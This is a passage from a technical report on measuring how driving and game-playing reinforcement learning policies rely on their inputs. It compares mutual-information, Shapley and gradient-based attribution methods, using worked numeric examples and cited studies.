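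Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues propose a closely related measure of causal strength. They cut the link from a cause to its effect and feed the effect independent draws from the cause's usual distribution. The cause's strength is how far this shifts the effect's probabilities, averaged over real situations. They prove that it equals the conditional mutual information plus a correction that is never negative. For the lead car's speed, the correction is 0.75 bits, which brings the conditional value of 0.41 back up to 1.16. If one input is an exact copy of another, its conditional mutual information is zero, so the measure equals the correction.

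Randomising a feature doesn't solve the problem of rare events if the random draws keep the feature's original frequency. A pedestrian flag that is on in 0.1% of time steps still scores at most 0.0114 bits. The analyst could instead switch the flag on in half of the scenes. It would then score 0.9 bits if the agent brakes for every pedestrian and brakes for other visible reasons in 10% of scenes. Maximising the score over all possible frequencies gives the channel capacity. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues regard this as a measure of potential rather than actual influence, and prefer to keep the observed frequencies because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data.

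### The dispute over impossible scenes

Random values can produce impossible observations. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues repeat an example of a shuffled dataset that contains retired children. A shuffled driving log could contain one car inside another, or a vehicle with a length but no width.

Such scenes can be common even when each value is realistic by itself. In the Gaussian example, the two speeds differ by more than 1.34 units in only 0.3% of logged moments. If the analyst draws one speed independently, the two differ by that much in about 34% of the resulting scenes.

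A trained model's response to such inputs may be an accident of training. Hooker and Mentch (2019) tested this in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, using an outcome that depended on one feature plus a little noise, but not on a second feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 200 examples. The forest's predictions mostly followed the first feature where there were examples, but varied with both features elsewhere, because each tree used the prediction from whichever nearby region had examples. Shuffling the second feature moved many test points into the regions without examples, so the feature seemed important.

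In a larger simulation with ten features, Hooker and Mentch found that the importance rankings for random forests and neural networks placed two correlated features above three others with the same true effect. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct.

These results show that a model's reliance on a feature may have no bearing on how the model behaves with realistic inputs. They don't show that interventional measures are wrong about the model. The forest's output did change with the second feature, so the forest relied on it by this report's definition.

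Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend random replacement on causal grounds. They distinguish the properties of real objects from the numbers fed into an algorithm. Two real speeds may be correlated because of traffic, but within the algorithm each number is a separate cause of the output, and an experimenter can change either one alone. On this view, a question about the algorithm doesn't depend on which combinations of inputs occur in the real world.

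Conditional replacement can make an input seem to matter when the function ignores it. Suppose a function returns its first input and ignores its second, which always equals the first. To measure what the second input contributes, an analyst might treat the first as unknown and fill it in with values that are realistic given the second. The output would then follow the second input perfectly. If the analyst instead filled in the first input from its overall distribution, the second would have no effect.

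This argument applies when the analyst fills in *the other inputs* realistically. For a stochastic policy, this gives the probability of the action given one feature, which is used to compute the single-feature score and the 0.75 bits for the ignored speed. The argument doesn't apply when the analyst replaces *the feature itself* with values that are realistic given all the others. That replacement gives the conditional mutual information, which is zero for any input that a memoryless policy ignores.

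The experiments by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum do not resolve the worry about impossible inputs. They compared the two kinds of replacement on linear functions, where the correct attributions are known, and random replacement did better. But a linear function responds to a change in an input in the same way everywhere, including far from the data. Hooker and Mentch also got the correct ranking with linear models, and got incorrect rankings only with flexible models such as neural networks. Most driving policies are models of this kind.

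Borgonovo and colleagues propose a way to generate more realistic values. They convert each feature to a Gaussian scale, predict it from the other features, shuffle the prediction errors among the examples, and convert the results back. If a Gaussian distribution describes the dependence between the converted features, the new data have the same distribution as the original. But the resulting score measures only what a feature adds to the others, so a signal with a perfect duplicate would again score zero.

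*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the two approaches depends on the application. For a driving agent, random replacement suits questions about sensor faults, because a broken speed sensor can return numbers that don't fit the rest of the scene. Realistic replacement is better for explaining ordinary driving. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the interventional calculation but uses only combinations of values that resemble the data. In a driving log, an analyst could replace all seven numbers for a vehicle together and reject any scene in which two vehicles overlap.

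Allowing only realistic replacements can also hide behaviour that matters for safety. Suppose a policy makes an emergency stop whenever two obstacle detectors disagree. Each detector reports an obstacle half the time, and the two never disagree in the log. The logged action therefore never varies, so every measure computed from the log alone is zero, as is any measure that allows only realistic replacements. Setting one detector's output at random makes the two disagree half the time and gives a score of 1 bit.

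### Querying the policy

Both the conditional and the interventional measures are much easier to compute when the analyst can run the policy, because a stochastic policy returns the probability of each action for any observation. An analyst with only a log must estimate how the action depends on more than a thousand inputs.

The calculation uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

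$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Conditional mutual information is the average of $\log_2 \frac{p(a \mid x_i, o_{-i})}{p(a \mid o_{-i})}$ over the log. For a memoryless policy, the numerator is the policy's own output. The denominator is that output averaged over the values the feature could have had, given the other inputs:

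$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid o_{-i}) = \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid o_{-i})\,\pi(a \mid x', o_{-i}).$$

Therefore

$$I(X_i;A \mid O_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}_{O}\big[D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid O)\,\|\,\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid O_{-i})\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_O$ is the average over logged observations. In practice, the analyst takes a logged observation, queries the policy, replaces the feature several times, queries the policy again each time, averages the new outputs, and computes the divergence of the original output from that average. Repeating this over the log and averaging the results gives the estimate.

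In the red-light example, if replacements are equally likely to be red or green, the average probability of braking is 0.5, and the divergence is about 0.53 bits for either colour. For the 2025 policy of Cornelisse, Pandya and others, the divergence would be a sum of 91 terms, one for each possible action.

Only the distribution of replacement values is left to model. Conditional mutual information requires predicting one feature, or one group of features, from the rest of the observation. Interventional mutual information needs no model, because the analyst can copy the value from a randomly chosen moment in the log. To match the interventional formula exactly, the starting observation must also have a randomly drawn value for the feature. Starting from real observations instead gives the causal strength of Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues. For a recurrent policy, the analyst must also hold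 the network's memory fixed between queries.

*Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) used the same kind of calculation to measure how much a simulated robot's action influences the next state of an object. The probabilities of the next state were unknown, so the researchers had to train a neural network to predict it. A driving policy outputs the corresponding probabilities itself, which removes the error that comes from estimating them.

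The number of replacements affects the estimate. The estimator that Seitzer and colleagues used compares each sampled value with an average that includes it, so an estimate from $K$ values cannot exceed $\log_2 K$ bits, or 4 bits for 16 values, and tends to be too low. Leaving the original value out of the average removes this limit but tends to make the estimate too high.

### Choosing or crediting several features together

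Scoring each feature by the information it adds to all the others gives zero to both features in a duplicated pair, even if the pair as a whole is decisive. Other methods score sets of features.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen et al., 2018) trains a second network to select, for each observation, a fixed number of features that have as much mutual information as possible with the model's output. Because this mutual information is hard to compute directly, a third network learns to predict the output from the selected features alone. The better its predictions, the higher the guaranteed minimum for the mutual information.

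Selecting a set improves on ranking features by their separate scores because including both the signal and brake lights that match it brings no benefit, and the lane and the exit can be chosen together. But the method selects features that predict the action, whether or not the policy uses them, so it could equally well choose the brake lights and leave out the signal. The selection itself can also reveal the action. If the selecting network chose the vehicle's width whenever the light was red and its length whenever the light was green, the predicting network could infer the braking from which feature it received.

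Another approach divides the total information among the features using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Each player's share is the amount the payoff increases when they join, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Beechey and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and passing a vote takes a majority. Any two parties can pass a vote and no party can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

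SAGE, which Covert and others introduced in 2020, applies this idea to a model's accuracy. As Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe it, the payoff for a set of features is how much knowing them reduces the model's prediction error. To apply this to a driving policy, one can treat the policy's own action as the thing to predict and measure error as $-\log_2$ of the probability given to that action. The average error is $H(A)$ with no features known and $H(A \mid X_C)$ with a set $X_C$ known, if the analyst fills in the unknown features realistically. The payoff is therefore

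$$H(A) - H(A \mid X_C) = I(X_C;A).$$

Each feature's share is the information it adds about the action beyond the features before it, averaged over all orders in which the features can be added. By the chain rule, the shares add up to the information the whole observation carries about the action. The shares are 0.5 bits each for the lane and the exit, and about 0.27 bits each for the signal and its matching brake lights.

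These shares don't separate reliance from correlation. In the Gaussian example, the speed that the policy ignores adds 0.75 bits if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its share is the average, about 0.38 bits. The speed that the policy uses gets 0.78 bits. Filling in the unknown features at random instead gives the ignored speed 0 bits and the used speed 1.16, but it produces impossible scenes again. Beechey and colleagues (2023) use realistic values, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. They criticise earlier work that applied SHAP, a popular Shapley package, to policies, because SHAP implicitly treats the features as independent.

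The number of possible sets doubles with each additional input, so computing exact shares for 1,124 inputs is infeasible. Sorting the inputs into ten groups leaves only 1,024 possible sets, and for larger numbers an analyst can average over a random sample of orders.

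## How does it compare with gradient-based attribution?

Interventional measures replace a feature with values from elsewhere in the log, which can be a large change. Gradient-based attribution is based on the effect of an infinitesimal change. It scores each input by the derivative of the policy's output with respect to that input, or by a quantity built from such derivatives. The scores are quick to compute because standard software already calculates derivatives to train neural networks, but the analyst needs the network itself and not just a log of its driving.

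### Three methods, and a braking curve

Let $F(x)$ be one output of the policy for an observation $x$, such as the steering angle or the probability of braking. The plain gradient score of input $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) describe the gradient in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* as how much a change in each input would change the prediction in a small neighbourhood around $x$. To compute it, the analyst runs the network forwards on $x$, then applies the chain rule backwards, layer by layer, from the output to the inputs. A single backward pass gives the scores of all 1,124 inputs.

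The plain gradient can be misleading because it describes only the immediate surroundings of one observation. Suppose that an agent sets its brake command, from 0 for no braking to 1 for full braking, according to the gap $g$ to the car ahead in metres:

$$b(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(g-20)/2}}.$$

At a gap of 20 metres the braking command is 0.5, and it falls by 0.125 per extra metre. At 5 metres the command is 0.9994, but it falls by only about 0.0003 per extra metre, because the car can hardly brake any harder. The gap's gradient score is therefore about 450 times lower at 5 metres, where the gap causes the hardest braking. Researchers call this problem *saturation*. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the value of the input, but that gives only 0.0014 at 5 metres.

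Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deal with saturation by adding up slopes along a path. The analyst chooses a baseline observation $\bar{x}$ to represent the absence of the features and moves in a straight line from the baseline to $x$. The score is the average gradient along the way, multiplied by the total change in the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

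With a baseline gap of 40 metres, where the agent barely brakes, the path to 5 metres passes through the steep part of the curve. Averaging the slope at four evenly spaced gaps gives a score of 1.04, and the exact integral is 0.9994, which is almost the full command. The score depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 10 metres, where the agent already brakes hard, the same 5-metre gap would score about 0.006.

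The integrated gradients of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(\bar{x})$, a property called *completeness*. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes two more principles that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. *Sensitivity* requires a non-zero score for a feature if the observation and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. It also requires a score of zero for any variable that the function doesn't depend on. *Implementation invariance* requires identical scores for two networks that compute the same function. Mutual information doesn't meet sensitivity's zero-score requirement. In the Gaussian example, the unused speed has a gradient of zero everywhere but scores 0.75 bits.

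Selvaraju and others introduced Grad-CAM in 2017 for use with images. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of *feature maps*, which are coarse grids recording where each learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the output with respect to every cell in the last layer's feature maps, and averages the gradients within each map to get that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. A region is bright if it contains patterns that raise the output. The method needs no baseline, but it cannot score an input such as the car's speed, which doesn't pass through the convolutional layers.

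### Heat maps of driving agents

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes an early way to make heat maps for a driving network without gradients. NVIDIA trained the network, PilotNet, on human driving to turn a camera image into a steering command. The method averages the feature maps in each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers, enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the one below, multiplies the two, and repeats this down to the image. The bright regions included lane lines, the bases of cars and, on an unmarked road, the parked cars along its edge.

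This procedure never uses the steering command. Replacing the three layers that convert feature maps into steering with random ones would leave the heat map unchanged, so the map can't show by itself that the bright objects affect steering. Bojarski and colleagues therefore ran a test on 200 images. They expanded the bright regions by 30 pixels, shifted only those regions sideways, and recorded the change in steering. The median change was nearly as large as when they shifted the whole image, and much larger than when they shifted only the background. This is evidence that the network relies on the highlighted regions, but the margin is too wide for the test to separate the effect of a lane line from that of the road beside it.

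In *Carl-Lead*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2021) used plain gradients on an agent that crosses junctions in a simulator by choosing a target speed of 0, 10, 20 or 30 km/h. The agent estimates a *Q value* for each speed, the future reward it expects after choosing it, and takes the speed with the highest value. Cai and colleagues computed the size of the gradient of this value with respect to an image made from lidar data and a map. In the example they show, the gradients were largest around other vehicles while they were in the way, and spread along the agent's route once it was clear.

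A Q value depends on how promising the situation is as well as on the speed chosen. If an approaching truck lowered the Q values of all four speeds equally, the gradient would highlight the truck even though it had no effect on the agent's choice. The gradient of the difference between the two highest Q values would better show which inputs the agent's choice relies on.

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) applied integrated gradients to an agent that races in the video game Gran Turismo 7. The agent consistently won from last place in a field of 20 cars. Ten times a second, it receives a 64 × 64 pixel camera image and 18 numbers about the car's motion and controls, and it outputs a change in steering angle and a combined throttle and brake command. The baseline was a blurred copy of the image, in which each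 pixel was the average of the 7 × 7 block around it. Lee and colleagues computed gradients for 20 images between the blurred and sharp versions and displayed the pixels that made up the top 90% of the attribution.

Near opponents, these pixels lay mostly on the lower parts of cars and their shadows. On straights, they lay on treelines, the skyline and the vanishing point of the road. Lee and colleagues also traced gradients back through the agent's memory and found that earlier frames contributed to its current action. A variant trained without the memory could not overtake any opponent, which supports this finding.

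The heat maps cover only the pixels, though. The other 18 inputs include the current steering, throttle and brake settings. Like the previous action in the traffic-light example, these would probably have high mutual information with the next action whether or not the agent uses them. Integrated gradients could score them on the same scale as the pixels and would give them zero if the network's output did not depend on them.

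### From slopes to bits

Suppose a log contains gaps spread evenly between 0 and 40 metres and records the brake as "on" whenever the command exceeds 0.5. On the braking curve, this happens for every gap below 20 metres, which is half the time. The gap determines whether the brake is on, so their mutual information is 1 bit. A gap of 5 metres is as informative as one of 19 metres, even though the curve is almost flat at 5 metres.

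Mutual information has its own form of saturation, which comes from the driving log. If the log covers only a traffic jam where the gap never exceeds 10 metres, the brake is always on and the gap scores 0 bits. Integrated gradients from a 40-metre baseline would still attribute almost all of the braking command to the gap.

With one input, a formula links the two kinds of score. Let the action be $A = f(X) + N$, where $f$ always rises or always falls as $X$ increases, and $N$ is a small amount of random noise that is independent of $X$. For continuous variables, entropy becomes *differential entropy*, which can be negative:

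$$h(X) = -\int p(x)\log_2 p(x)\,dx.$$

Mutual information is $h(A) - h(A \mid X)$. Once $X$ is known, only the noise is uncertain, so $h(A \mid X) = h(N)$. Because the noise is small, $h(A)$ is close to $h(f(X))$.

The remaining step is to express $h(f(X))$ in terms of the slope. Where $f$ has a slope of 2, it spreads the same probability over twice the distance, which halves the density. In general, the density of $f(X)$ at the point $f(x)$ is $p(x)/|f'(x)|$. Taking $-\log_2$ of this and averaging gives $h(f(X)) = h(X) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2|f'(X)|]$, and therefore

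$$I(X;A) \approx h(X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2|f'(X)|\big] - h(N).$$

The first term depends on the driving data, the second on the policy's gradient, and the third on the noise. A policy that responds twice as strongly everywhere scores 1 bit more if the noise stays the same. Changing the units from metres to kilometres lowers the first term and raises the second by the same amount.

Because the formula averages the logarithm of the slope, flat stretches reduce mutual information more than steep ones raise it. Suppose $X$ is spread evenly over its range. One policy has a slope of 1 throughout, and another has a slope of 1.9 over half the range and 0.1 over the other half. Their average slopes are equal, but the second policy's mutual information is about 1.2 bits lower.

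The formula can underestimate the mutual information but never overestimates it, because independent noise cannot reduce differential entropy. For the braking curve with noise of standard deviation 0.01, it gives about 1.5 bits. The true value is higher because, where the curve is flat, the noise is not small relative to changes in the command. For example, gaps of 5 and 6 metres produce commands of 0.9994 and 0.9991.

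With several inputs, the formula no longer gives the single-feature score, because an onlooker who knows one input is also uncertain about the others. In the earlier policy that subtracts the agent's own speed from the lead car's speed, each slope has a size of 1, so the formula would give each speed 1 bit. Each scores only 0.42 bits because the other speed acts as extra noise.

A version of the formula still works if the onlooker knows all the other inputs and $f$ always rises or always falls with $X_i$:

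$$I(X_i;A \mid O_{-i}) \approx h(X_i \mid O_{-i}) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|\right] - h(N).$$

The derivative in the middle term is the plain gradient score. If the other inputs almost determine $X_i$, the first term becomes very negative and the approximation fails. The true conditional mutual information then approaches zero, but the gradient does not change. To describe a feature whose value is set at random, one replaces the first term with $h(X_i)$ and averages the middle term over the random draws.

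### Inputs on which the measures disagree

The table compares the single-feature mutual information with the two gradient scores.

| | Mutual information | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A log of inputs and actions | The network | The network and a baseline |
| What it describes | An average over the log | One observation | One observation relative to a baseline |
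| Units | Bits | Command per unit of input | Same as the command |
| Unused input correlated with a used one | Usually positive | 0 | 0 |
| Lane and exit, scored separately | 0 bits each | Not zero | Depends on the baseline |
| Gap in the braking example | 1 bit over the log | About 0.0003 per metre at 5 metres | 0.9994 at 5 metres |
| Main cost | Many logged moments and an estimate of their probabilities | One forward and one backward pass | One pass of each kind per step, such as 20 |

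Ranking inputs by plain gradients makes the result depend on the inputs' units. A gradient per metre of gap is not comparable with one per metre per second of speed, and dividing speeds by 100 before they enter the network makes their gradients 100 times larger.

Gradients detect inputs that work in combination, but averaging the gradients over a log can hide these inputs. Suppose a network computes the probability of a lane change as $l + e - 2le$, where $l$ is the car's lane and $e$ is the side of its exit, with 0 for left and 1 for right. The gradient with respect to the lane is $1 - 2e$, which is 1 for an exit on the left and −1 for an exit on the right. It is nonzero at every moment, which shows that the lane matters, but it averages to zero over a log split evenly between left and right exits. Averaging the gradient's absolute value avoids this cancellation.

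Integrated gradients can miss the combined effect of lane and exit side even at a single moment. If the baseline is the left lane with a left exit, both inputs score zero for a car in the right lane with a right exit, because the probability of a lane change is zero at both the baseline and the actual input. If the car's exit is on the left instead, the lane gets the entire score.

The measures also disagree about *suppressor variables*, which help a model only by cancelling noise in another input. Suppose a radar reading equals the true gap plus an independent calibration error, and the agent observes both the reading and the error. A policy that subtracts the error from the reading responds only to the true gap, so the error has no mutual information with the policy's action. But the action's gradient with respect to the error is as large in magnitude as its gradient with respect to the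 reading.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises plain gradients, integrated gradients and many other methods for giving importance to suppressors, which are inputs that have no statistical association with what the model predicts. This objection is fair if "important" means statistically associated. But if it means that the policy relies on the input, the gradient correctly gives importance to the calibration input, because the car would misjudge the gap if that input failed.

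Gradients can also rank duplicated inputs differently from one training run to the next. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in training, networks that compute $x_1$, $x_2$ or $5x_1 - 4x_2$ all produce the same driving, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). Each pair is correct for its own network. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that ranking two collinear features amounts to a coin flip, and propose averaging Shapley-based scores over an ensemble of models. Mutual information gives both inputs the same score for all three networks.

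### Tests on image classifiers and game agents

An attribution method should at least give different results for networks that have learned different things. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in two ways. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the other, they trained networks to memorise shuffled image labels with over 95% accuracy, and compared their heat maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

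Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced the same heat maps no matter how many layers were randomized. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

Integrated gradients had mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers from the top down. When they took the signs of the scores into account, the correlation between the original and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the sizes of the scores remained similar, and a bird was still recognisable in the heat map after several blocks of layers had been randomised. This happens because the formula includes the factor $(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, which gives large scores to pixels that differ from the baseline,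 whatever the network has learned.

This is a concern for the Gran Turismo heat maps. An image differs most from its blurred copy at edges, and treelines, skylines and the lower outlines of cars are edges. The agent may well use these edges, but the visual analysis by Lee and colleagues doesn't include a comparison with a randomised network, which would help show whether the pattern comes from training.

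Later papers were more favourable to gradient methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising the network's weights changed the heat maps from every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified. It also suggested that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so noise might cause part of the change. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified the gradient-times-input method so that the outline of a digit disappeared from the heat map when the network had been trained on randomised data. A heat map that passes such tests depends on the network, but it may not identify the inputs the network relies on.

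Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined what researchers infer from heat maps of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence. They then trained agents on two Atari games, changed the state of the game, and recomputed three kinds of heat map, one of which used gradients.

In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks. The heat map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened if they moved them one way and strengthened if they moved them the other. The highlighting depended on the tunnel's position, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

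In Amidar, a maze game, the heat maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, such as holding it fixed or changing it at random. All four affected the agent's rewards, typically because it died earlier, yet the highlighting of the score hardly changed. The correlation between changes in highlighting and changes in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

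The heat maps correctly showed that the agent relied on the displayed score, but not which changes to the score would harm its performance. Mutual information would not have shown this either. Amidar is deterministic, so the score roughly indicates how far the agent has got and would help predict its next move even if the network didn't use it.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) responded to both sets of criticisms with a stricter procedure in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the scores within each object, average these totals over a fixed set of inputs, and follow the averages through training. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the averages must come from the network's weights and not from edges in the images. They also test the agents' behaviour and repeat the analysis with several attribution methods, including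 plain gradients. They accept that the averages alone cannot establish that a policy uses an object.

### Different policies with the same attribution

Integrated gradients also have a limit that better testing cannot remove. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, attribution methods that are complete and *linear* can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of its scores for each function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

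The braking curve shows how completeness causes the problem. With one input, the integrated gradient at 5 metres is $b(5) - b(40)$, whatever the curve does in between. Suppose the curve changes only between 4 and 6 metres, keeping its value at 5, so that the agent eases off the brake as the gap shrinks from 5 to 4.5 metres. The score is still 0.9994, so an analyst can't tell from the score alone whether the agent would brake more or less if the gap were slightly shorter. The plain gradient gives the direction for small enough changes, but not for a change of several metres.

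The theorem is about what can happen in a flexible class of models, so it doesn't show that attribution fails for a typical driving policy. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. For the braking agent, this means running the policy with a gap of 4.5 metres. Mutual information can't replace such tests, because an agent that braked only for gaps above 20 metres would also score 1 bit.

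### Scoring a whole behaviour

A gradient usually explains one output for one observation, whereas mutual information describes a whole log. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a particular sequence of interactions, or the entire policy. None of these categories quite fits a question such as why a car tends to tailgate, which concerns a pattern across many drives but only part of the policy.

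Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, address this gap with what they call Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning. They define a *behaviour measure* as any function that assigns a number to a policy, with a higher number for a stronger tendency. Their example for tailgating is

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D_{\text{close}}}\big[1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\big],$$

where $D_{\text{close}}$ is a fixed set of observations in which the vehicle ahead is near. The score is the average probability that the policy does not choose to slow down. Because the observations are fixed, the score doesn't depend on which situations the policy gets itself into, and an analyst can differentiate it without simulating any driving.

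Rachum and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a simulated four-lane highway. They picked six observations in which an agent had changed lane or accelerated and crashed two time steps later, and used the average probability of those actions to measure collision behaviour. They tracked this measure as an agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping right, and later learned to drive faster but collided more often.

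Their proposal mainly uses gradients with respect to the network's weights, which would help identify the training experiences that strengthened a behaviour. For inputs, they suggest adapting the Shapley method of Beechey and colleagues so that each feature's share is its contribution to the behaviour measure instead of to the agent's reward. They have not implemented either adaptation. Averaging the size of the input gradients over the observations in $D_{\text{close}}$ would be simpler.

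Mutual information over the same observations would measure how well the inputs predict whether the policy slows down. If a policy slows down with a probability of 0.1 in every close scene, its tailgating score is 0.9, but no input in those scenes has any mutual information with whether it slows down, because the probability is the same whatever the input.

To find the input responsible for a behaviour, the analyst has to compare situations. Rachum and colleagues suggest measures that subtract the probability of an action in one observation from its probability in another. For the red-light agent, the probability of braking is 0.8 higher on red than on green, however rare red lights are, whereas the mutual information is close to zero on the motorway, where red lights are rare.

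Choosing the observations is the difficult part. If an analyst defines overtaking by what a policy does 20 metres behind another car, a policy that waits until 10 metres will get a low score even though it overtakes just as often. A fixed set may also include observations that a policy never reaches in its own driving, where it may behave oddly.

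## Why can the value be infinite, or depend on the choice of bins?

Unlike most of the agents in the examples so far, many driving policies output a continuous action with no random noise added. For example, NVIDIA's PilotNet always produces the same steering command for the same camera image. For a deterministic policy like this, the mutual information between the action and the whole observation doesn't measure how the policy uses its inputs.

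### Deterministic policies

If the actions are discrete, an onlooker who knows the whole observation has no doubt about the action. The conditional entropy $H(A \mid O)$ is therefore zero, and

$$I(O;A) = H(A).$$

Suppose one agent brakes whenever the light is red, and another brakes whenever a random digit in its observation is even. If the light is red half the time, both agents brake half the time, and the mutual information is 1 bit for each. An analyst could calculate this value from the actions alone.

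If the actions are continuous, the value is infinite. To see why, divide the range of steering angles into bins of width $\Delta$, and let $A^\Delta$ be the bin that contains the angle. The binned action is discrete, so its mutual information with the observation is its entropy. A narrow bin around the angle $a$ has a probability of about $p(a)\Delta$, which gives

$$I(O;A^\Delta) = H(A^\Delta) \approx h(A) - \log_2 \Delta,$$

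where $h(A)$ is the differential entropy. Each time the analyst halves the bin width, the value rises by about 1 bit. There is no limit to how narrow the bins can be, so the mutual information with the exact angle is infinite.

Conditional mutual information has the same problem. In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt (2025) study an output that two inputs determine exactly. They prove that if knowing one input still leaves a continuous range of possible outputs, the conditional mutual information between the output and the other input is infinite. If the known input already fixes the output, the value is zero. Conditioning on the other inputs can therefore show that a deterministic driving policy relies on a continuous feature, but the score is infinite whether the feature's effect is strong or weak.

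### Why a single feature usually has a finite value

Suppose a policy computes the steering angle as the sum of two contributions, one from the bend of the road and one from the car's position in its lane. In the log, these contributions are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 4 degrees for the bend and 3 degrees for the position, so the steering angle has a standard deviation of 5 degrees.

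The policy has no randomness, but an onlooker who knows only the bend is still uncertain about the position, which acts as noise with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The squared correlation between the bend and the steering angle is $16/25$, so the bend's mutual information with the angle is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1-\tfrac{16}{25}\right) \approx 0.74 \text{ bits}.$$

The same calculation gives 0.32 bits for the position.

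These finite values depend on how much the other inputs vary. If the car kept so close to the middle of its lane that its position contributed a standard deviation of only 0.3 degrees, the value for the bend would be 3.74 bits, although the policy would respond to the bend in the same way.

A single feature can still have an infinite value if it sometimes determines the action by itself. Suppose an agent's braking normally depends on many inputs, but depends only on the gap to the car ahead when that gap is under 10 metres. Even if this happens 1% of the time, the gap's mutual information with the braking command is infinite. An analyst who bins the command might not notice, because halving the bin width would add only about 0.01 bits to the estimate.

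### What the bins do to a ranking

The table shows the steering policy's values in bits for four bin widths. Only the steering angle is binned.

| Bin width | Whole observation | Bend alone | Position alone | Bend, if position is known | Position, if bend is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 3.38 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 3.06 | 2.66 |
| 1° | 4.37 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 4.05 | 3.64 |
| 0.5° | 5.37 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 5.05 | 4.63 |
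| 0.1° | 7.69 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 7.37 | 6.95 |

The single-feature values hardly change, but the whole-observation value more than doubles. A report that the observation carries 5.37 bits about the steering therefore means little without the bin width. A feature's share of the total also depends on the bin width. The bend alone accounts for about a fifth of the information with 2-degree bins and about a tenth with 0.1-degree bins.

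The conditional values also grow without limit, but the difference between them approaches 0.42 bits. The bend therefore still has a higher value than the position, as long as the analyst uses the same bins for both.

Other rankings can reverse when the bin width changes. Suppose a policy steers 20 degrees left, straight ahead or 20 degrees right equally often, depending on its route. It also corrects for crosswind by up to 0.1 degrees either way, with all corrections equally likely. With 1-degree bins centred on whole degrees, the route scores 1.58 bits and the wind scores 0. With 0.01-degree bins, the route's score is unchanged, but the wind's rises to 4.32 bits. Both rankings are valid, but most people who ask what an agent relies on would want the one that puts the route first.

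### A worked case

*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* compares agents by the reward they earn per bit of mutual information between state and action. The agents control simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, and some get extra reward in training for action sequences that are easy to predict or compress. In the main comparison the policies are deterministic, so the mutual information reduces to the entropy of the actions. The researchers recorded each agent's actions over 50 episodes, sorted them into bins (apparently 100 per action dimension), and computed the entropy from the bin frequencies.

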